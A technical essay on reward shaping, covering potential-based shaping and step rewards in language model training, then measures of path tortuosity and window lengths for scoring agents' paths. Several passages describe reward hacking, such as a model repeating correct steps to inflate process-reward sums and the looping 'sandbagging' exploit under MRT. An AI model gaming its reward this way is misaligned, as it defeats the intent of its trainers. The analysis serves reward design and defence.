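The other common error concerns the end of an episode. After T steps the shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In a finite episode the first term does not vanish, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the previous one, but no step follows the last to subtract what it added. The paper's remedy, taken from earlier work, is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero.

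Suppose a bicycle starts 1,000 metres from the goal, its potential is the number of metres by which it has approached the goal, and rewards are not discounted. A rider that falls 100 metres short has collected 900 points. If the fall ends the episode and the final state has a potential of 900, the rider keeps those points. If the final state has a potential of zero, the last step subtracts 900 points.

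The rule applies to every kind of ending, including a time limit. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a repair that sets the potential to 0 at the last step of each episode, wherever the agent is. In Klassen's row the goal has a potential of 9, although the theorem requires 0 when there is no discounting. This does no harm in the example because every completed run ends at the goal and gains the same 9 points. If there were a second ending with a potential of 0, the goal would have an unearned advantage of 9 points over it.

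Some designers deliberately leave the final potential in place. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task that rewards only reaching the goal. With terminal potentials of zero, every failed attempt from the same start has the same return, however close it came to the goal. Its method keeps non-zero terminal potentials so that near misses get higher returns, giving up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

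In language model training, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, made the same trade while stating that the guarantee still held. They trained a model to score the quality of reasoning on 103,000 pairs of reasoning traces, all of which led to correct answers. They then used the score in training other models, with the reward

r = r_v × [1 − α + α × σ(r_t)]

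Here r_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r_t is the thinking score, σ maps that score to between 0 and 1, and α is 0.2. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, and a correct one gets between 0.8 and 1.

To prove policy invariance, Zhang, Li and colleagues treat the thinking score of the unfinished text as a potential and add up the differences. The prompt has a potential of zero, so the total is the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T), where Φ(s_T) is the score of the finished answer. The theorem requires the final potential to be zero in an episode that ends, but then the total would also be zero and the thinking score would have no effect on the return. The potential also depends on whether the final answer will be correct, which is not a property of an unfinished text.

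The set of optimal policies does change. For example, suppose two correct answers have squeezed scores of 0.9 and 0.4. Both earn 1 under the original reward, but they earn 0.98 and 0.88 under the new one. A policy that always gives the second answer is therefore optimal only under the original reward.

A weaker guarantee still holds. Every correct answer earns more than every wrong one, so if a policy can always answer correctly, the best policy under the new reward will do so. True shaping would also preserve the ranking of imperfect policies, which matters because real models make mistakes. The new reward can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. A model that is right 90% of the time with a squeezed score of 0.2 earns 0.756 on average, while one that is right 85% of the time with a score of 0.9 earns 0.833.

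The training method, GRPO, increases the influence of the thinking score. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only in the thinking score, and the division cancels the factor of 0.2. The score then determines the whole update, however small α is.

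The reward still raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average from 27.9% to 31.8% on science and general reasoning benchmarks and from 20.4% to 24.2% on mathematics, compared with rewarding only correct answers. The score was useful because it distinguished between correct answers. A designer who copies the method should test whether models learn to exploit the scorer, since the theorem doesn't rule that out.

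### Paying a language model for each step

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual description of language model training, in which the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The text only grows, so the model never returns to an earlier state and, strictly speaking, cannot go through a cycle. But it can repeat a step and, if each step is scored separately, receive the reward again.

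A process reward model scores individual reasoning steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) gives the training objective as the expected sum of these scores. The model being trained decides how many steps to write, so it can raise the sum by repeating itself. If a sound step and its restatements each score 0.9, ten restatements add 9 points.

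*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao et al., 2024) reported this exploit in models that learned to repeat correct but unnecessary steps. It proposed two corrections, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero, so steps above the threshold earn nothing and steps below it lose points. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, so the intermediate scores cancel when added up over the solution.

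*Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) replaces the sum with a minimum. In its min-form credit assignment, a step's value is the lowest score from that step to the end of the solution, on the reasoning that an argument is no better than its weakest step.

The following table applies each rule to a solution whose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, and to the same solution with the third step repeated ten more times:

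| Rule | Four steps | With ten repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.3 | 12.3 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Delta changes the optimal policy, even though it looks like a difference in potential. After the cancellation, only the score of the first step remains, and the model chooses that step. Likewise, the rewards from any later step onwards add up to that step's own score. Delta therefore still rewards the model for writing steps that score well, but no longer for writing more of them.

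### Charging for length

Clip, Delta and the minimum make a repeated good step worthless without making it costly. Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, add a cost by changing the discount. Their program divides an answer into segments at points where the model is very uncertain about the next token. At each boundary it makes the model break off and answer immediately, several times, and uses the share of correct answers as the potential. Segment k then receives

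A_k = R + α[γ_kΦ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k)]

R is the reward for the final answer, and α is 0.3. The discount γ_k falls linearly with segment length, from 1 when the length is near zero to 0.9 at a reference length, and stays at 0.9 for longer segments.

The bracket equals the gain in potential minus (1 − γ_k)Φ(s_{k+1}), a term that Ai and colleagues call a "reasoning tax". If the model has an 80% chance of answering correctly and adds a segment that doesn't change that chance, the bracket is −0.08 for a segment of the reference length and −0.04 for one half as long.

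The formula has two gaps. When the potential is 0, padding isn't penalized, so a model that is stuck can keep repeating itself. Once a segment exceeds the reference length, adding more tokens to it doesn't raise the rate.

Ai and colleagues accept that a variable discount changes the optimal policy, and they regard the change as an improvement because the original objective does not penalize long answers. In place of policy invariance, they offer a proof that correct answers of any length receive a higher total than wrong ones. They also add the bracket directly to the advantage, the number that scales the training update for a segment. The telescoping proof covers sums of rewards, so it would not apply directly to this method even with a constant discount.

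Ai and colleagues compare SHAPE with an earlier method called MRT, which gives each segment a bonus proportional to R − Φ(s_k). In a correct solution with R = 1 and potentials of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at the start of its segments, these differences add up to 1.5. If the solution first drops from 0.2 to 0.1 and returns to 0.2 before continuing as before, they add up to 3.2. The model can therefore gain by lowering its chance of success and then raising it again, a looping exploit that Ai and colleagues call sandbagging. Rewarding the difference in potential removes this advantage, because the penalty for the drop cancels the reward for the recovery.

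The researchers tested the methods on five mathematics benchmarks with three small models:

| Model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

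SHAPE had the highest average accuracy and the shortest answers on all three. This does not show how much the length-dependent discount contributed, because SHAPE also chooses segments differently from MRT and gives more credit to tokens where the model was uncertain. MRT's answers were also shorter than those of GRPO, which trains on the final result alone, so any sandbagging under MRT did not make its answers longer overall than GRPO's.

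### Straightness as a potential

The straightness index can be used as a potential even though it depends on the path the agent took, not just its current position. Okudo and Yamada (2021) proved in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* that the potential may depend on the whole history of visited states. The proof is the same telescoping sum, with histories in place of states.

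Okudo and Yamada's potential rises by a fixed amount each time the agent reaches the next subgoal in a series. An agent that circles back through a subgoal gains nothing, because its history already includes that subgoal. They collected subgoals from human participants and tested the method on two navigation tasks and a pick-and-place task. Agents learned faster with this potential than with a simpler one that was high only in the subgoal states.

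Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for language model agents, whose decisions depend on everything in their transcript. Their result requires the discount in the shaping term to match the discount in the return, and the final potential to be zero. These conditions rule out the two implementation errors described above.

The potential may also change during training, as long as the program uses the same value when it subtracts a potential as when it added it. Harutyunyan and colleagues converted arbitrary rewards, such as the bonus for moving right or down in their grid, into potentials that depend on the action and the time. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), later researchers showed that this conversion can alter the optimal policy. They proposed reducing the shaping reward to zero by the end of training instead.

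When straightness S is the potential, the shaping reward for going from history h to the longer history h′ is γS(h′) − S(h). To learn from this reward properly, the agent needs its state to include its starting point and the distance travelled so far, because these and its current position determine S.

Suppose there is no discounting, and S counts as 0 before the agent moves and again when the episode ends. Two rides then receive these shaping rewards:

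| Ride | First step | Rest of the ride | End of the episode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| One lap of a circle | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The circling rider loses its point gradually as the path curves back, and the straight rider loses it at the end. Both finish with a net reward of zero from this signal, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The signal may still affect learning, because it lowers the agent's reward at the moment it turns. But if circling maximizes the task reward, it is still optimal.

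If the designer keeps the last value of S instead of setting it to zero, the straight ride earns 1 and the lap earns 0. The progress reward is then no longer policy-invariant, so it can outweigh a loop in the task reward. It can also make behavior worse in tasks without a loop, for example by making an agent avoid the shortest way round a building.

The size of the reward matters too. S never exceeds 1, so with a single score for the whole path, a circling agent forgoes at most the weight the designer gives that score. The boat in the lagoon collected points on every lap, so to make circling the worse choice, the weight would have to exceed everything the boat could gain by circling for a whole episode, or the program would have to compute S repeatedly over shorter stretches.

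## Choosing a measure of path shape

The straightness index is one of several measures of tortuosity. Others use turning angles, the length of the path at different scales, or the direction of a goal. One measure can rate a path as straight when another rates it as highly tortuous, and some give a circling agent almost the same score as one that travels in a straight line.

The names of these measures are not a reliable guide to what they calculate. Zhang and colleagues use "path efficiency" for D/L. *DeepTRACE brings flexible machine learning to single-molecule track analysis*, a paper on the movement of single molecules, uses the same name for

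D² / (n × Q)

where n is the number of steps and Q is the sum of the squared step lengths. If all the steps are equally long, this equals S², so the L-shaped walk that scores 0.71 on the first definition scores 0.5 on the second.

### Directed paths and search paths

Whether the straightness index is suitable depends on how the agent chooses its direction. McLean's *Animal trajectory analysis with trajr*, a guide to a software package for analysing animal tracks, distinguishes two models. In both, each step misses its intended direction by a random angle. The agent in a directed walk always aims along the same compass bearing, while in a correlated random walk it aims each step in the direction of the previous one, so its errors add up and it gradually loses its original direction.

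In *How to reliably estimate the tortuosity of an animal's path*, Benhamou (2004) concluded that the straightness index reliably measures the efficiency of a directed path but is unsuitable for a random search path. The formulas collected in *Random walk models in biology* (Codling, Plank and Benhamou, 2008) show why it is unsuitable.

The simplest search path is an uncorrelated walk, in which the agent takes n steps of length l and chooses each direction at random. Because the steps are unrelated, their contributions to the squared displacement simply add up, and the average of D² is nl². After many steps the agent's coordinates follow a normal distribution. The average distance is then √π/2, or about 0.886, times the square root of the average squared distance, which makes the average D about 0.886 × l√n. The path length is nl, so

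expected S ≈ 0.886/√n

Suppose a second agent tries to follow a fixed bearing, and the cosine of its heading error averages 0.6. On average, each step moves it 0.6 of a step length along the bearing, so its displacement and path length both grow in proportion to n, and S settles at 0.6.

| Steps | Expected S, uncorrelated search | Expected S, directed walk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.60 to 0.65 |
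| 100 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

The searching agent's behavior does not change, yet its index falls by two-thirds between 10 and 100 steps. The index also falls, though later, if the agent tends to keep going forward. If the cosine of its turning angle averages 0.9, the expected index is roughly 0.37 after 100 steps, 0.12 after 1,000 and 0.04 after 10,000.

Ecologists can therefore use S to compare search paths only if the paths have similar numbers of steps. The termite study met this condition by using a fixed window. Rewarding an exploring agent for the straightness of whole episodes would give longer episodes lower scores, even if the agent searched equally well in all of them.

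Real paths do not always fit one model. Wolf, Baldy and colleagues (2024), in *Geometrical multiscale tortuosity of desert ant walking trajectories*, measured how much desert ants changed direction over distances that varied by a factor of more than 100. They found the random component typical of searching even when the ants were approaching a goal, where they had expected fairly straight paths. A designer who knows that an agent has a goal should still check whether S changes with the number of steps.

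### Measures based on turning angles

Sinuosity combines turning angles with step lengths. trajr's manual gives the original version, which Bovet and Benhamou published in 1988, as

sinuosity = 1.18σ/√p

where σ is the standard deviation of the turning angles and p is the mean step length. This version requires steps of equal length. Benhamou's corrected version of 2004 does not, and it suits a wider range of turning angles:

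sinuosity = 2/√(p[(1 + c)/(1 − c) + b²])

Here c is the mean cosine of the turning angles, which is 1 if the agent never turns and 0 if it turns at random. The term b is the standard deviation of the step lengths divided by their mean.

The corrected formula comes from comparing path length with the square of the displacement. In a random walk both grow in proportion to the number of steps, so their ratio approaches a constant instead of zero. An uncorrelated walk with steps of 1 metre has a sinuosity of 2 whether it lasts 100 steps or 10,000. With the same step length and c at 0.9, the sinuosity is 0.46, the same as for an uncorrelated walk with steps of 19 metres, so the two agents would spread out equally fast in the long run.

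Unlike S, sinuosity depends on the unit of length. According to radiatR's guide, its unit is one over the square root of a length, so a walk that scores 2 in metres scores 0.2 in centimetres. A designer who penalizes sinuosity therefore has to rescale the penalty whenever the unit changes. Sinuosity also has no upper limit, although *Route learning and transport of resources during colony relocation* (Deeti, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes it as running from 0 to 1.

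Maximum expected displacement, or E-max, comes from *Animal navigation* (Cheung, Zhang and colleagues, 2007), which compared two ways of holding a straight course. An animal can check its direction against an external reference, such as a compass, or rely on sensing its own rotations. With a compass it can travel arbitrarily far from its starting point, but without one its expected displacement has a limit, however many steps it takes.

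The limit is the sum of a series. If the agent makes a random error at each step and the errors have a mean cosine of c, the first step takes it c step lengths in the intended direction on average. The second adds c², the third c³, and so on, which gives

E-max = c + c² + c³ + … = c/(1 − c)

The limit is 9 step lengths when c = 0.9 and 99 when c = 0.99, so a higher value means a straighter path. The limit applies to the average position over many walks. A single agent usually gets further away as it keeps walking, but in an unpredictable direction.

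A 2008 sequel by Cheung and colleagues extended the result to agents whose errors are biased to one side and found that, without a compass, their expected path is approximately a logarithmic spiral. *Walking in circles* reports experiments in which animals in an all-white arena with no visual landmark did tend to walk in circles.

These formulas fail on circles. The cosine of a turning angle is the same for a left turn as for a right turn, so neither corrected sinuosity nor E-max distinguishes an agent that always turns left from one that alternates. Suppose a bicycle rides round a circle of radius 20 metres, and a program records 36 positions per lap. The bicycle turns 10 degrees at each position, so c is 0.985. Its sinuosity is 0.09, compared with 1.07 for an uncorrelated walk with the same steps. Its E-max is 65 step lengths, although it never gets more than about 11.5 step lengths from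 its starting point. A bicycle that alternated between 10-degree left and right turns would have the same sinuosity and E-max while travelling almost straight.

The trajr manual describes another straightness score with this flaw, the length of the average vector of the turning angles. On a regular circle all the turning angles are equal, so the score is exactly 1, the same as for a straight line.

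Bailey (2019), in *Modelling and Analysis of Individual Animal Movement*, lists a more general formula for sinuosity that includes s, the mean sine of the turning angles. The sine is positive for turns in one direction and negative for turns in the other:

sinuosity = 2/√(p[(1 − c² − s²)/((1 − c)² + s²) + b²])

If left and right turns balance, s is 0 and this formula is the same as the corrected one. On a circle with equal steps, c² + s² is 1 and b is 0, so the sinuosity is infinite. A program that used sinuosity as a penalty would have to cap it.

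Even this version can be exploited, because it assumes that each turn is independent of the others. If an agent rides one lap to the left and the next to the right, in a figure of eight, its left and right turns cancel out. Its sinuosity is again about 0.09, while its straightness index is 0. Sinuosity is therefore a poor choice for stopping a looping exploit, though it can describe how an animal searches.

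### Fractal dimension

Fractal dimension describes how the measured length of a path depends on the size of the ruler. In the dividers method, a program steps along the path with a fixed opening δ, as a navigator might with dividers on a map, and adds up the steps. A large opening cuts across small bends, so the measured length grows as δ shrinks. For a fractal curve it follows the rule

L(δ) = k × δ¹⁻ᶠ

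where k is a constant and f is the fractal dimension. If f is 1, as for a straight line, the opening makes no difference. If f is 2, halving the opening doubles the length.

The rule assumes that f is the same at every scale the researcher uses. Turchin (1996), in *Fractal Analyses of Animal Movement*, objected that animal paths generally do not meet this assumption. In a correlated random walk, the estimate should rise smoothly from near 1 at very small scales to near 2 at very large ones, and several sets of field data followed that pattern. Turchin advised ecologists not to use fractal dimension unless they had shown it was constant over some range of scales.

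One can estimate f from how much the typical displacement grows when the number of steps doubles. For the walk with a mean cosine of 0.9, the estimate rises from 1.04 between 1 and 2 steps to 1.24 between 10 and 20, and to 1.86 between 100 and 200. The dimension a researcher reports for the same behaviour therefore depends on the range of scales they choose.

Codling and colleagues add that the true dimension of any such walk in the plane is 2, because the path would eventually fill the plane. Values between 1 and 2 measure c only indirectly, and they leave out step length, which also affects how fast an animal spreads out.

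Researchers still use the measure, partly because a change in its value with scale can be informative. According to the trajr manual, it may be useful for studying animals that behave differently at different scales. Bailey notes that ecologists have used it successfully to compare the paths of ducks, albatrosses and zooplankton, but such comparisons must use the same scales.

Unlike the other measures, fractal dimension can also be read as a measure of how fully a path covers the plane. This matters for search because, as *Fractal landscape method* points out, an animal searching for something tries to cover the space, not just to turn more. Fractal dimension is 2 for a path that fills an area and 1 for a path that covers no area, such as a straight line or a circle. So it can help to evaluate a search, but it would not reveal that an agent was going in circles.

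### Displacement towards the goal

None of the measures so far depends on where the goal is. If the designer knows its position, the simplest correction is to count only displacement towards it:

goal efficiency = (distance to the goal at the start − distance at the end)/L

This runs from −1 for a straight path away from the goal to 1 for a straight path towards it, and a closed loop scores 0. Bailey uses a version for a goal so far away that its direction never changes. The numerator is then the displacement in that direction, and the result equals S times the cosine of the angle between the agent's overall displacement and the goal direction. For a single step, S is 1, so the efficiency is just the cosine, which measures the step's alignment with the goal.

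Bailey, Wallis and Codling (2018), in *Navigational efficiency in a biased and correlated random walk model*, found that turning towards the goal at every step is often not the best way to navigate when an animal's sense of direction is imperfect.

In this model, an animal chooses each step by adding two arrows. One points towards the goal, with a random error, and represents a direct cue such as a smell or a landmark. The other points in the direction of the previous step, also with a random error, and represents persistence. The animal weights the cue by w and persistence by 1 − w. The accuracy of each arrow is the mean cosine of its error, which is 1 for a perfect arrow and 0 for a useless one.

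Suppose the cue has an accuracy of 0.6 and persistence an accuracy of 0.95. An animal that follows only the cue has an efficiency of 0.60. If it gives the cue a weight of 0.3, the two approximate formulas in Bailey's thesis predict efficiencies of 0.83 and 0.73. Both are well above 0.60, and the simulated results often fell between the two formulas' predictions.

Persistence helps because the previous direction reflects many earlier readings of the cue. When the animal adds a little of each new reading, the errors partly cancel. The animal still needs the cue, because if it starts in a random direction and relies on persistence alone, its expected efficiency is 0.

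The best balance depends on the accuracy of both the cue and persistence. If the cue's accuracy is below 0.5, persistence should get more than half the weight once its accuracy exceeds about 0.8. If the cue's accuracy is between 0.5 and 0.9, that threshold rises to about 0.9. When persistence is very inaccurate, the animal should rely almost entirely on the cue. When persistence should get most of the weight, w needs to be chosen more carefully, because only a fairly narrow range of weights gives at least 95% of the maximum efficiency.

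Some field studies fit this picture. In research cited by Bailey on a prairie butterfly returning to its habitat, females gave the direction of home a weight of 0.38 and males 0.29. Elk foraging in winter gave the uphill direction a weight of 0.17. Grey seals close to their feeding or resting places, however, moved almost directly towards them, with a weight above 0.99. In the simulations of *The evolution of an 'intelligent' dispersal strategy*, animals looking for a new patch of habitat always evolved highly persistent walks. These tasks differ from travelling to a distant goal, so they show that animals rely on persistence but not that they use the best weight. The model also assumes open, uniform ground and a cue equally accurate everywhere.

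### Rewarding alignment at every step

A designer might reward each step by the cosine of the angle between the step and the goal direction. Bailey and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out, but it makes the source of the goal direction important.

A simulator can calculate the true direction even if the agent receives only a noisy reading. The policy with the highest average reward then navigates most efficiently, so training should favour some persistence. The agent can learn to persist only if it can remember its previous direction.

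On a real robot, the program may have only the same noisy reading as the agent. If it calculates the reward from that reading, an agent that follows every reading exactly gets a perfect score, even though its true efficiency in the example above would be 0.60. The reward would also penalize the more persistent agent, which did better.

In *Optimal switching between geocentric and egocentric strategies in navigation*, Peleg and Mahadevan studied a related strategy, inspired by dung beetles. Their model agent moves for a while without checking the preferred direction, then reorients. They asked how often it should reorient when its senses and movements are noisy. The agent drifts off course between corrections, so it is fairer to score its progress over a stretch that includes several corrections than to score each step.

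Rewarding the cosine alone also lets an agent gain reward by looping when steps can have different lengths. An agent could take ten steps of 1 metre towards a distant goal and return in one step of 10 metres. It would gain 10 points on the way out and lose 1 on the way back, for a net gain of 9 per loop.

Multiplying the cosine by the step length removes this exploit if the goal direction is fixed, because the gains and losses around any closed loop then cancel. If the goal is nearby, a smaller exploit remains. Suppose the agent circles the goal in 36 equal, straight steps, each starting and ending 20 metres from it. Each step cuts slightly inside the circle, so it starts at an angle of 85 degrees to the goal direction. The agent earns about 0.3 points per step and 11 points per lap, but no step ends closer to the goal than it started.

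Rewarding the actual reduction in distance gives 0 points for each of those steps. With the discount factor included, this is the potential-based reward from the earlier bicycle example. Dividing the total by L adds a preference for short paths but loses policy invariance, so the designer should have a reason to want that preference.

### Matching the measure to the task

When the goal is known, goal efficiency is usually better than S because it needs only the goal's position and does not reward a straight path in the wrong direction. If walls block the way, the designer can replace straight-line distance with the length of the shortest route.

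Keeping a heading is equivalent to moving toward a goal infinitely far away, so the designer can measure it by dividing displacement along the heading by the path length L. Turning angles alone are not enough, because an agent that turns slightly to the same side at each step can end up facing the opposite way without ever making a large turn.

A search needs a measure of coverage. Deeti and colleagues faced a similar choice when they studied an Australian ant colony moving to a new nest. They used the straightness index, sinuosity and E-max for walks between the nests. They did not use these measures for the short walks on which ants looped round one nest to relearn its surroundings, because those walks started and ended at the same place. For these loops they measured the greatest distance from the nest, duration, speed and the area enclosed by the outermost points.

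Rewarding an agent for the area its path encloses would be easy to exploit, because the agent could walk round the edge and never look inside. A safer method is to divide the area into cells and reward only the first visit to each, so repeating a loop earns nothing. The agent's state should include which cells it has visited so it can tell where rewards remain.

A patrolling agent is supposed to go in circles, so it should be judged on whether it visits the right places often enough. The radiatR package can count how often a track enters a goal zone and calculate the share of time it spends in each part of an arena. Both measures are useful for analysis, but an agent rewarded for entries could collect reward by stepping back and forth across the boundary of one zone. Rewarding the agent only for reaching checkpoints in the required order prevents this.

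| Task | Suitable measure | Main risk as a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a known goal | Reduction in distance to the goal, divided by L | Straight-line distance penalizes necessary detours |
| Keep a heading | Displacement along the heading, divided by L | A noisy compass can reward the wrong direction |
| Search an area | Share of cells visited at least once | The agent may cover ground without examining it |
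| Patrol | Checkpoints visited in order, and the time between visits | The agent may neglect places without a checkpoint |

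## Setting the length of the window

Scoring a path one window at a time, rather than all at once, gives the agent feedback before the episode ends. A sliding window moves along the path one recorded point at a time, while fixed windows divide the path into consecutive blocks.

Window length determines which loops lower the score. A short piece of a large circle is almost straight, so an agent can circle indefinitely and still score close to 1 in every window.

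### How much of a circle the window must cover

Suppose an agent rides round a circle of radius R and the window covers an arc of length w. The straight line between the ends of the arc has length 2R sin(w/2R), with the angle in radians. Dividing this displacement by the path length w gives

S = sin(x)/x, where x = w/2R

For a window longer than one lap the sine can be negative, and S is then the absolute value.

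The score S depends only on the fraction of a lap that the window covers. If a lap is about 5.7 windows long, x is 0.55 and S is 0.95, which an honest agent with slightly unsteady steering might not reach. When x is small, S is roughly 1 − x²/6, so an agent that doubles its radius cuts its shortfall, 1 − S, to about a quarter.

For circles of the two radii at which the bicycle rode, the scores are:

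| Window | Radius 20 m | Radius 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 50 m | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 100 m | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| 190 m | 0.21 | 0.50 |

The window must cover about 190 metres, or 60% of the lap, to bring the larger circle's score below 0.5. Once a window covers more than a full lap, the score never rises above 0.22, so a window long enough for a large circle also works for a small one.

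A similar limit applies to loops of any shape. If an agent stays inside an area d metres across, its displacement cannot exceed d, so its score cannot exceed d/w. A window of length 2d therefore keeps the score at or below 0.5.

These results assume that the window is a distance. If it is a duration, the agent can raise its score by slowing down. At 5 metres per second, a bicycle covers 190 metres in 38 seconds and scores 0.50 on the 50-metre circle. At 2.5 metres per second, it covers 95 metres in that time and scores 0.86. Setting the window in metres removes this advantage, but an agent that stops moving never completes a window.

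### Going back and forth

An agent can also shuttle back and forth along a straight line in legs of length a, where a is at least the window length w. A window that contains no turn scores 1. If the agent turns after travelling a distance u within the window, it travels the remaining w − u in the opposite direction, so its displacement is |2u − w| and its score is |2u − w|/w. This score averages one half over all possible positions of the turn.

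A share w/a of all windows contain a turn, and each of these loses half a point on average, so

mean S = 1 − w/2a

When the legs are ten times as long as the window, the mean is 0.95. The formula also holds for windows longer than one leg, up to a full round trip (w = 2a), where every window ends where it began and the mean is 0.

The average hides large differences between windows. A window centred on a turn scores 0 however long the legs are, so the lowest score along the path reveals back-and-forth movement that the average misses. But the lowest score is also 0 for an agent that turns round once for a good reason.

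Fixed windows make it easier for an agent to exploit the reward by shuttling. If the blocks are 50 metres long and the agent turns round at the end of each one, every block contains one straight leg and scores 1. A sliding window of the same length would give this path a mean score of 0.5. The agent can also score 1 in every block with longer legs, if each leg is a whole number of blocks long and it turns at the block boundaries.

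### What a long window costs

A long window delays the score. With blocks of 190 metres, a rider that turns back at the start of a block receives the penalty 190 metres later. At one step per metre and γ = 0.99, discounting reduces the penalty to 15% of its full value. A beginner that keeps falling after a few metres may never receive a score.

A long window also increases the penalty for necessary turns. Suppose that after every metre the program computes S over the last w metres and deducts k(1 − S) points, where k is a weight the designer chooses. A right-angle corner between long straight stretches lowers w successive scores by 0.19 on average, so the total deduction is about 0.19kw points.

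The designer can choose w and k together by computing the cycle sum. Suppose the agent still receives the faulty bonus of one point per metre of approach to a distant goal, with no loss for moving away. One lap then earns 2R points from the bonus and loses 2πRk(1 − S) points for its shape. The lap loses points overall when S falls below 1 − 1/(πk).

Shuttling towards and away from the goal earns a points per round trip. If the legs are at least half as long as the window, the deductions over the trip add up to kw, so legs longer than kw still pay. With shorter legs, the trip loses at most 2ka points. At k = 0.5 that is no more than the trip earns, so nearly all short shuttles pay too, but at a weight of 1 or more they do not. The next table gives the shortest window that makes the 50-metre circle unprofitable at each weight, and the consequences for other paths:

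| Weight k | Window needed | Cost of one right-angle corner | Shuttles that still pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 221 m | 21 points | Legs of almost any length |
| 1 | 146 m | 27 points | Legs over 146 m |
| 2 | 100 m | 38 points | Legs over 200 m |
| 5 | 62 m | 59 points | Legs over 312 m |

A heavier weight allows a shorter window and earlier feedback, but it also increases the deduction for turning a corner. None of these settings stops all back-and-forth movement, because on long legs the bonus grows with the length of the leg and the deduction does not. Defining the bonus as a difference in potential would remove the net gain from loops of every size, so a window is most useful when the designer cannot do this.

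### How ecologists choose a window

Ecologists have no standard window length. In *Quantifying animal movement for caching foragers*, Ironside, Mattson and colleagues (2017) write that researchers often divide paths into segments arbitrarily, and that the best way to divide them is still an open question. In practice, ecologists choose a window that makes a particular behaviour visible.

In *Large-scale two-photon calcium imaging in freely moving mice*, Zong, Obenhaus and colleagues (2022) tested whether a miniature microscope on a mouse's head changed how the animal ran. They tried sliding windows of 1, 2, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 seconds and chose 2.5 because it showed turning most clearly. With that window, they found that a 5-gram dummy microscope with a thick cable made mice turn less, while a 3-gram one with a thin cable did not.

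The mice ran in a box 80 centimetres wide, and the tortuosity analysis used moments when they were moving faster than 7.3 centimetres per second. At that speed a mouse covers 18 centimetres in 2.5 seconds and 73 in 10 seconds, so in the longest window the walls would often have forced it to turn. The researchers counted a mouse as turning when its path was nearly twice as long as its displacement. Over 2.5 seconds, a mouse running steadily in a circle at 7.3 centimetres per second would meet that threshold only if the circle's radius was below about 5 centimetres. The 2.5-second window suited the sharp turns they were studying, but it would have missed wide circling.

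Sims, Humphries and colleagues (2019) made a similar compromise in *Optimal searching behaviour generated intrinsically by the central pattern generator for locomotion*. They tracked fruit-fly larvae for an hour in an arena 24 centimetres square. They note that a shorter window smooths the track less and reveals more detail. They chose one minute, which showed the larvae alternating between straight runs and clusters of turns without losing the smallest movements.

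The researchers treated speeds above 0.55 millimetres per second as recording errors, so a one-minute window covers at most 33 millimetres of path. A larva could circle at a radius of 30 millimetres, well within the arena, and score at least 0.95 in every window. A biologist would notice the circles on a plot of the track, but a program that used only the score would not detect them.

Too short a window can also hide a regular pattern. In *Amino acids integrate behaviors in nerveless placozoans*, the animals' displacement looked chaotic when measured over 10-second windows. Measured over 5-minute windows, it rose and fell in a cycle of about 6 to 8 minutes, as the animals alternated between moving straight and turning on the spot. The distance they travelled stayed fairly steady, so the cycle came mainly from changes in straightness. The researchers also computed straightness over 60 minutes,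 which spans between seven and ten cycles and so cannot show them separately.

The tracking collars that Ironside and colleagues used on cougars limited their choice of window length. The collars recorded a position every four hours, and the researchers computed L/D, the inverse of the straightness index, over two consecutive steps, so each value spans eight hours. This length was useful because a cougar often leaves a carcass it has hidden, rests elsewhere and comes back to feed. L/D detected these short returns, while speed and turning angle were unreliable signs of feeding.

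The same researchers needed a much longer window to distinguish dens from kill sites. They counted visits within 100 metres of each position for eight weeks before and after it, because a mother would use a den for at most eight weeks before her cubs travel with her. A reward designer can likewise start from the longest cycle the agent could plausibly repeat.

The same window can be short for one agent and long for another. Mossi, Narvaz and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical signatures of microorganism motility under environmental stress*, filmed the single-celled organism *Paramecium* and young brine shrimp, and averaged L/D over overlapping windows of many lengths. In both species, the average rose with window length. *Paramecium* kept its direction for about 4 seconds and the shrimp usually for less than half a second, so a one-second window is short for *Paramecium* but long for the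 shrimp. A designer who uses a slow robot's window for a more agile one may therefore get different scores for equally good navigation.

Averaging L/D also has a drawback for a reward, because a single nearly closed loop can dominate the mean and an exactly closed one makes it infinite. If one window scores S = 1 and another S = 0.01, the mean of L/D is 50.5, while the mean of S is about 0.5. Averaging S keeps the result between 0 and 1. *Physical crowding truncates intrinsic Lévy-like motility into caste-specific movement regimes* averages S for each termite, using a five-second window that moves forward one second at a time.

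### Straight at one scale and winding at another

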